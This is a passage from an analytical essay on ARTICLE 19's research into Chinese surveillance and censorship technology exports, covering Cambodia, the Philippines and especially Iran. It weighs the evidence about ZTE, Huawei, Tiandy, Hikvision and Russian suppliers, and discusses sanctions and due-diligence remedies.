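ARTICLE 19 often could not find out who had sold what, and its recommendations begin with transparency. It wants governments to publish their cooperation agreements with China and to consider putting them in a national database. In July 2022, Thailand's government announced a cybersecurity agreement with China in its official gazette, but when ARTICLE 19 asked for details through an intermediary, the foreign ministry denied that the agreement existed.

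ARTICLE 19 also recommends an independent human rights impact assessment, a study of how a project could affect people's rights, that starts at procurement and continues through design and use. For the Phnom Penh cameras, an assessor would need to know whose faces are on the watchlist, how long police keep footage, who else can see it, and how someone stopped by mistake can complain. Before signing, the buyer can still write limits into the contract or leave out face recognition. Making these changes after installation usually costs more and requires the supplier's help.

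A government that wants to monitor its critics may have little reason to commission an honest assessment or act on the results. ARTICLE 19 also asks technology companies to publish their own assessments, but it relies on the UN Guiding Principles, which are not binding. In February 2023, the Cambodian government closed Voice of Democracy, an independent news outlet that had investigated Chinese projects, so fewer journalists there would be able to follow up on a published assessment.

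Public scrutiny has more effect where people can object. Catherine Tai of CIPE, a group that promotes market reforms, gave Hendrix the example of Safe Philippines, a plan for Huawei to install 4,000 cameras around Metro Manila. It stalled after citizens and journalists objected. Some of their concerns were about national security, so this was only partly a human rights victory, but it shows that public debate before installation can stop a project.

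### "If not us, then China"

ARTICLE 19 applies the same standard to democracies, saying that they and their companies should not sell infrastructure or dual-use technology to any government where the risk of abuse is high. Deep packet inspection, for example, is dual-use because it can help a network operator manage congestion or help a government block a newspaper.

The usual objection is that China will make the sale instead. Caster told Hendrix about a senior official at a democratic country's embassy in Cambodia who had promoted a company from that country to help build the National Internet Gateway. The official defended this by saying "at least it's us and not China". Caster did not name the country or the company, so others cannot check the story.

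He answers by pointing to the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. Before China had strong technology companies of its own, he says, it relied heavily on the American firm Cisco to build the system. A censorship system isn't democratic just because its supplier comes from a democracy. He adds that companies have responsibilities under the UN Guiding Principles, whatever their competitors do.

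This is a good answer to the claim that Western involvement makes such a project acceptable, but it doesn't show that refusing would protect anyone. If Huawei could install the same gateway next month at the same price, a European company's refusal would not make Cambodians any freer. Refusing makes a practical difference only when the alternative is slower, worse or more expensive, or when several suppliers refuse together.

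Pakistan's case gives some support to both sides. Chinese technology apparently replaced a Canadian system, so Pakistan did have another supplier. But the earlier Canadian sale had not kept China out or given Pakistan a less censored internet. A Western company that justifies a sale by the influence it will have over the customer should be able to say what it would use that influence to prevent.

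### Price, need and the wish to watch

Another objection is that Caster overstates the role of ideology, when most buyers simply want equipment they can afford. CSIS wrote in 2019 that Chinese equipment is cheap and works, and that most developing countries will choose a vulnerable system over an expensive one. The African Union signed a new agreement with Huawei even after the reports about the AU headquarters. CSIS's *Techno-Authoritarianism* similarly says that in much of the world "cost trumps security".

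Others dispute the idea that China steers its customers' decisions. Jiaman Hu argues in The Diplomat that these governments understand China's strategic interests and make a rational choice about which foreign dependence they can best manage. American platforms already set many of the rules in their markets, so avoiding Chinese suppliers would not make these governments independent. Carrozza and Bruni (2023), in *China's Digital Silk Road and Malaysia's Technological Neutrality*, likewise find that Malaysia has shown "considerable agency" between the United States and China. For example, it chose Sweden's Ericsson for its first 5G network in 2021, then announced in 2023 that Huawei would build a second.

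Caster concedes much of this. He told Hendrix that useful criticism has to begin with people's need for connectivity, or its recommendations will be bad. In *How China's model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia*, Noubel asked him why Asian elites support the Digital Silk Road. He said they want economic and digital development, "sometimes intentionally coupled" with a wish to surveil or control their own people.

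He does not say how often the second motive applies, and it probably depends on the product. A government can buy a Huawei mobile network because its citizens need phone service. A police force may also choose a face-recognition system based on price, but if it is buying one, it already wants to identify people in the street.

Caster mainly proposes funding alternatives. In the Ghost Island Media interview, he cited the European Union's Global Gateway, an infrastructure programme he would like to have stronger human rights rules, and Japan, which has sometimes invested more than China in the region with much less publicity. This could work for networks, where the buyer mainly needs an affordable connection. It would do little about police cameras unless the funders also refused to pay for them. He also thought American efforts had been inadequate even before the Trump administration cut the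 budget of USAID, the aid agency that ran many of them.

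## 2026: Chinese surveillance technology in Iran

ARTICLE 19 published *Tightening the Net: China's Infrastructure of Oppression in Iran* on 9 February 2026, with Caster as lead author. A month earlier, Iran had cut off its internet while security forces killed protesters. Estimates of the dead range from thousands to more than 30,000. ARTICLE 19 traces Chinese help with Iranian surveillance and censorship to 2010 and names four companies: ZTE, Huawei, Tiandy and Hikvision. According to The Algemeiner's *China Played Key Role in Iran’s Digital Crackdown on Protesters, Report Shows* (2026), ARTICLE 19 says that all four still operate in Iran despite international sanctions and that Chinese companies there often use front companies.

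The evidence varies widely by company. ZTE signed a contract, while the best-known Huawei documents record only offers. Tiandy has a visible sales network in Iran today, and Iranian distributors use Hikvision's name in their advertising.

### ZTE and Huawei

In December 2010, ZTE signed a contract worth €98.6 million, then about $130.6 million, with the Telecommunication Company of Iran, which had a near monopoly on landlines. Business Standard's *Chinese firms help Iran spy*, a Reuters investigation from March 2012, draws on the contract documents and a 907-page packing list. The list included ZXMT, a system ZTE marketed as a "turnkey solution for lawful interception" and "Invisible to the targets". Reuters showed the list to a former telecoms manager in Iran and to a former ZTE engineer who had helped install ZXMT in another country. Both said the list contained parts for monitoring calls,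 text messages and internet traffic, and that ZXMT used deep packet inspection.

Caster describes this as a $130 million contract to start a nationwide monitoring system. That overstates the surveillance part of the contract, because the $130 million covered networking equipment in general and Reuters gave no separate price for the ZXMT.

Nokia Siemens Networks had sold TCI a centre for intercepting phone calls before ZTE became a supplier. The Tor Project, which distributes software for browsing undetected, had evidence that Iran was using deep packet inspection in 2010. ZTE's packing list dates from July 2011, so at least some of the earlier equipment probably came from elsewhere.

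ZTE told Reuters that it sold only "standard" equipment in Iran. Days later, The Register (2012) reported that ZTE was no longer seeking new business there but was still vague about the surveillance system. ZTE has since said it stopped doing business in Iran in 2016. The 2010 contract cannot disprove that, so ARTICLE 19's claim about current operations needs newer evidence.

The Huawei documents concern MobinNet, a wireless broadband company that was preparing to launch in 2010. One of Huawei's Chinese partners offered MobinNet a "Lawful Interception Solution", developed by Huawei, which would let security agencies monitor subscribers' traffic in real time. Huawei also gave MobinNet a marketing presentation on deep packet inspection. The offer does not establish that MobinNet bought the system, and The Gentle Light, summarising the Reuters reporting, notes that it is unclear how widely Iranian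 operators used such systems. Caster writes only that Huawei "sought" deals with MobinNet, but Raaznet's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of Surveillance and Interception of Citizens* (2026) names Huawei and ZTE as suppliers of surveillance systems.

A less famous Huawei contract is better evidence. In August 2009, Huawei and a British company, Creativity Software, won a contract to supply the mobile operator MTN Irancell with a system for locating phones, according to Creativity's press release. Operators can use such systems for ordinary services, but the authorities can use the same data to find out where someone is.

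Huawei (2011) complained in November 2011 that a news report "grossly misrepresents" its business in Iran. The next month it said it would seek no new customers there and limit its work for existing ones. Caster acknowledges that many analysts think Huawei has become more cautious because of sanctions, but he believes transfers of Chinese technology continue.

### Tiandy and Hikvision

The US Commerce Department added Tiandy to its Entity List in 2022, citing the company's role in surveilling Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It also accused Tiandy of "enabling the procurement of U.S.-origin items" for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force that answers directly to Iran's Supreme Leader. The wording does not specify the items or how the Guards used them. In 2023, the Wall Street Journal reported that Guard units had bought Tiandy products, according to Kharon, a company that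 researches sanctions risks.

Kharon also traced Tiandy's sales network in Iran. A company called Tiandy Center described itself as a distributor of Tiandy products and in July 2025 listed 18 offices across the country. Tehran's mayor reportedly planned to spend €400 million, about four times the size of the ZTE contract, on smart cameras from unnamed Chinese companies. City documents named one vendor as "Tidndy", apparently a misspelling of Tiandy. The purchase was only a plan, and the link to Tiandy depends on that reading of the name.

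Hikvision told the Guardian that it had left Iran eight years earlier, around 2018. But Kharon found that in December 2025 an Iranian distributor, Elm va Sanat Hafez Gostar, was advertising itself as a representative of Hikvision, Dahua and Tiandy. The distributor's website listed the national traffic police among its customers. Tiandy Center told prospective dealers that they could represent Hikvision and Dahua too.

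Both accounts could be true, because the distributor could be selling old stock, buying cameras from a trader in another country, or using Hikvision's name without permission. Its customer list does not show which brand the traffic police bought, or when. Kharon's findings therefore make it plausible that Hikvision cameras are still on sale in Iran, but they do not show that Hikvision itself still operates there. The serial number of a recently made camera would be much stronger evidence, because Hikvision should be able to tell who first bought it.

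### The link to Xinjiang

ARTICLE 19 argues that Iran now uses surveillance technologies that China first deployed against Uyghurs, according to RFE/RL's *Chinese Tech Offers Blueprint For Iran's Digital Crackdown, New Report Says*. The same companies appear in both places, and the two countries' police forces also have ties. China's top police academy has run courses for senior Iranian officers since 2015, and Iran's police university signed a formal agreement on exchanges and training in 2018. Kharon cites a Carnegie Endowment finding that China uses such courses to export policing methods it has applied most prominently in Xinjiang. Such courses often come with business opportunities for Chinese surveillance companies.

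This makes it likely that Iranian police have learned about Chinese methods. It does not show that they have bought a system like the IJOP, which combines many kinds of data to flag people for investigation. None of the known contracts is for such a system.

Caster also compares Iran's internet shutdown with Xinjiang's. China cut off the region's internet for ten months after the unrest in Urumqi in July 2009. He argues that China had little need for such blanket shutdowns as its censorship became more precise. By this measure, Iran in January 2026 was closer to Xinjiang in 2009 than to China today. ARTICLE 19 found that the blackout also disrupted banking, healthcare and emergency services, according to Iran International's *China’s digital playbook helps shape Iran’s online repression* (2026). Filtering like China's might have avoided some of that damage.

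### Laws and institutions

Caster told RFE/RL that "the full picture" includes the norms and institutions behind the equipment. In Iran's case, he mainly means "cyber sovereignty", the doctrine that each state may control the internet within its borders as it sees fit. Iran applies it through the National Information Network, a domestic network that the state filters and monitors and can keep running when it cuts off the global internet.

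He gives three kinds of evidence for Chinese influence on it:

- The timing. In 2010, China published a white paper setting out the doctrine, and Iran took its first serious steps towards the network.
- The institutions. In 2012, Iran created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace, whose growing powers resemble those of the Cyberspace Administration of China.
- The officials' own words. Iranian ministers, members of parliament and regulators have said that Iran should learn from China.

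The timing is weak evidence because, as Caster notes, Iranian officials had talked about a "halal" internet several years earlier. He also says little public information exists about direct contact between the two regulators. The officials' statements are more convincing, but they show that Iran admired the Chinese model, not that China helped build Iran's.

Iranian officials also disagree about how far to follow China. In May 2026, Deputy Communications Minister Ehsan Chitsaz said that copying China's domestic internet was "in no way feasible" because Iran lacks China's huge population and digital market. Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, a digital security organisation, described Tehran's system as much simpler than China's. He said in *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* that Iran adds restrictions to infrastructure it already has, which makes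 its approach cheaper for other governments to copy. If he is right, Iran could itself become a model for them.

Iran's rules on cameras illustrate Caster's general point about laws. Holistic Resilience's *Policymaking and Institutional Mapping of Surveillance and Interception on Citizens* (2025) explains that Article 64 of Iran's 2023 hijab law requires government bodies, banks and private companies to give police access to their footage. A separate system, SAPTAM, approves cameras in shops and can store their recordings where police can reach them. Under these rules, police can use cameras sold to shops and banks for surveillance without buying the cameras themselves.

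During the protests of 2022, a bank's camera filmed a man named Mansur handing out leaflets, and security forces obtained the footage. They then went to his 13-year-old daughter's school to arrest her. She was seriously injured while intelligence agents were pursuing her, and still has neurological damage. The authorities needed only access to the recording and a way to identify him, so the make of the camera hardly mattered.

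### How well does face recognition work in Iran?

Iranian officials have claimed since 2022 that they use face recognition to enforce the dress code. A Holistic Resilience study published by Raaznet found little sign of a national system. It describes limited pilots in places such as metro stations and shopping centres, with cameras poorly connected to identity databases. Much of the hardware consists of Chinese cameras bought through intermediaries.

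But police can often identify people without recognising their faces. During a campaign in 2025 to enforce the hijab in Tehran, Mashhad, Shiraz and Isfahan, it worked roughly like this:

1. A camera recorded a car's number plate, or a device known as an IMSI catcher imitated a mobile phone mast and collected the identifiers of nearby phones.
2. Officials looked up the car's owner, or used a database called Shahkar to match the SIM card to a national ID number.
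3. The authorities sent a warning by text message to the person or, in some cases, to their family.

This requires good records more than advanced AI. The method can also identify the wrong person, because a car's owner may not be in it.

The best evidence of face recognition in Iran concerns a Russian product. In *Eyes of Iran*, an investigation for the journalism network Forbidden Stories, Abdelilah and Métézeau (2026) used leaked contracts to show that Iran acquired FindFace, made by the Russian company NtechLab. In August 2019, NtechLab authorised an Iranian start-up to integrate the software into local systems. A November 2020 licence, costing about €80,000, covered searches of recorded pictures and video. A 2021 contract, for about €180,000, added live identification from 200 cameras. An internal company document confirmed that the Revolutionary Guards and the Ministry of Intelligence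 used the software.

This partly changes Raaznet's account. Holistic Resilience blamed the slow progress in part on the lack of reliable Iranian algorithms, but the security agencies had a foreign one by then. The 200 cameras still fit its main finding, since a national network would need far more. The recorded-video licence may matter more, because police could film a protest and later search the footage for people to arrest. Abdelilah and Métézeau could not verify that this happened in January 2026. Their expert, Nima Fatemi, assumes the system was operational then because the authorities were using everything they had.

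The FindFace contracts matter to Caster's argument because they show that Chinese cameras are only one part of the system. The cameras may supply the images while Russian software identifies the faces. Russian companies are also involved in Iran's telecommunications networks. In 2023, Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, found from leaked emails that the mobile operator Ariantel had selected the Russian company Protei to supply deep packet inspection and other network components, according to Global Voices' *Iran’s digital prison was built with the help of Russians* (2026).

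### The January 2026 shutdown

Caster writes that China's direct role in the shutdown is "not known" and that a Russian-made electronic warfare system is the most likely cause of the disruption to Starlink, the American satellite internet service. When RFE/RL asked whether Chinese expertise had helped to create the National Information Network, he said there was "no smoking gun, per se". He explained that both governments keep such cooperation secret, so some conclusions have to rely on context and history.

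This is a fair way to argue that China influenced Iran over many years, but it can't show what would have happened without that influence. Caster accepts that states like Iran "don't need encouragement to be authoritarian", and Iran had other suppliers before and after the ZTE deal. His case is stronger as a claim that Chinese companies and ideas made control easier than as ARTICLE 19's claim that they were the foundation of it.

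In addition to using equipment against satellite internet, Iran passed a law in 2025 that made possessing a Starlink terminal a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. Security forces also went door to door seizing terminals.

In his later article, written after China launched a new Five-Year Plan in March 2026, Caster considers what might come next. Iran gained access to military-grade signals from BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, in 2021, and announced plans in 2025 to replace the American GPS with it. Satellite internet terminals rely on GPS, so a country that no longer needs GPS itself could jam it with less disruption to its own services. He also mentions that in September 2025 a Chinese space centre launched a prototype firewall that uses AI to filter satellite internet content. He fears that China, though still far behind Starlink in deploying satellites, could eventually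 offer such controls to partners, including Iran. The research for *Tightening the Net* ended before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, so it does not cover the internet controls Iran used during the war.

### One camera, two middlemen

ARTICLE 19's *An update on our work in 2026* (2026) calls on governments to impose targeted sanctions on non-Iranian companies that enable digital repression, scrutinise shell companies more closely, and resist cyber sovereignty in international bodies. Iran International adds recommendations for stronger export controls, more transparency from companies, and support for tools that help Iranians get around censorship. These tools could help people regardless of who supplied the equipment, but the measures aimed at suppliers depend on tracing a sale.

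Suppose a Hikvision camera reaches Iran's traffic police in three steps:

1. Hikvision sells it to a trading company in Dubai.
2. The trading company sells it to a distributor in Tehran.
3. The distributor sells it to the police.

Hikvision's own records would show only a sale in Dubai.

Sanctions on the trading company would work until its owners registered another one under a new name. Doing so takes time and money and may make a bank suspicious, but the cameras will probably keep arriving at a higher price. To make sanctions last longer, investigators have to find the people behind the companies, which can be hard even with leaked documents. In the FindFace case, one contract carried the stamps of two buyers above a single signature, and Abdelilah and Métézeau identified one of the buyers as a shell company for the state.

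Sanctions on Hikvision itself would be harder to dodge, but the evidence would have to show more than a Tehran distributor using its name.

Export controls such as the Entity List mainly affect American parts, and the ZTE deal shows that they might achieve little. Its packing list included HP printers, Dell monitors and Cisco switches, although the makers said they knew nothing of the deal and HP's contracts prohibited resale to Iran. But the former ZTE engineer said the surveillance system itself contained no American parts, so tighter American controls might have blocked these products without stopping the wiretapping equipment.

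Human rights due diligence should be less vulnerable to middlemen, because a distributor has to advertise to find customers. Kharon found the traffic police on a public website, and Hikvision could have done the same. It could then demand that the distributor stop using its name, trace the serial numbers of any new cameras, and cut off the dealer that supplied them. A contract clause requiring partners to obey the law is not enough. NDTV reported that when a bid to an Iranian mobile operator offered embargoed HP equipment, Huawei said that its partner Skycom had submitted the bid and that Huawei required its partners to obey the law.

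Outside pressure could make such checks more likely. SOMO, a Dutch group that researches multinational companies, points out that some makers of surveillance cameras used in Iran have European business partners and investors. Those partners and investors could ask for the serial-number checks before putting in more money. Such pressure is more likely to work on Hikvision, which says it has left Iran, than on Tiandy. Tiandy's distributor lists 18 offices in the country, so the company would hardly need an investigation to learn that its cameras are going there.
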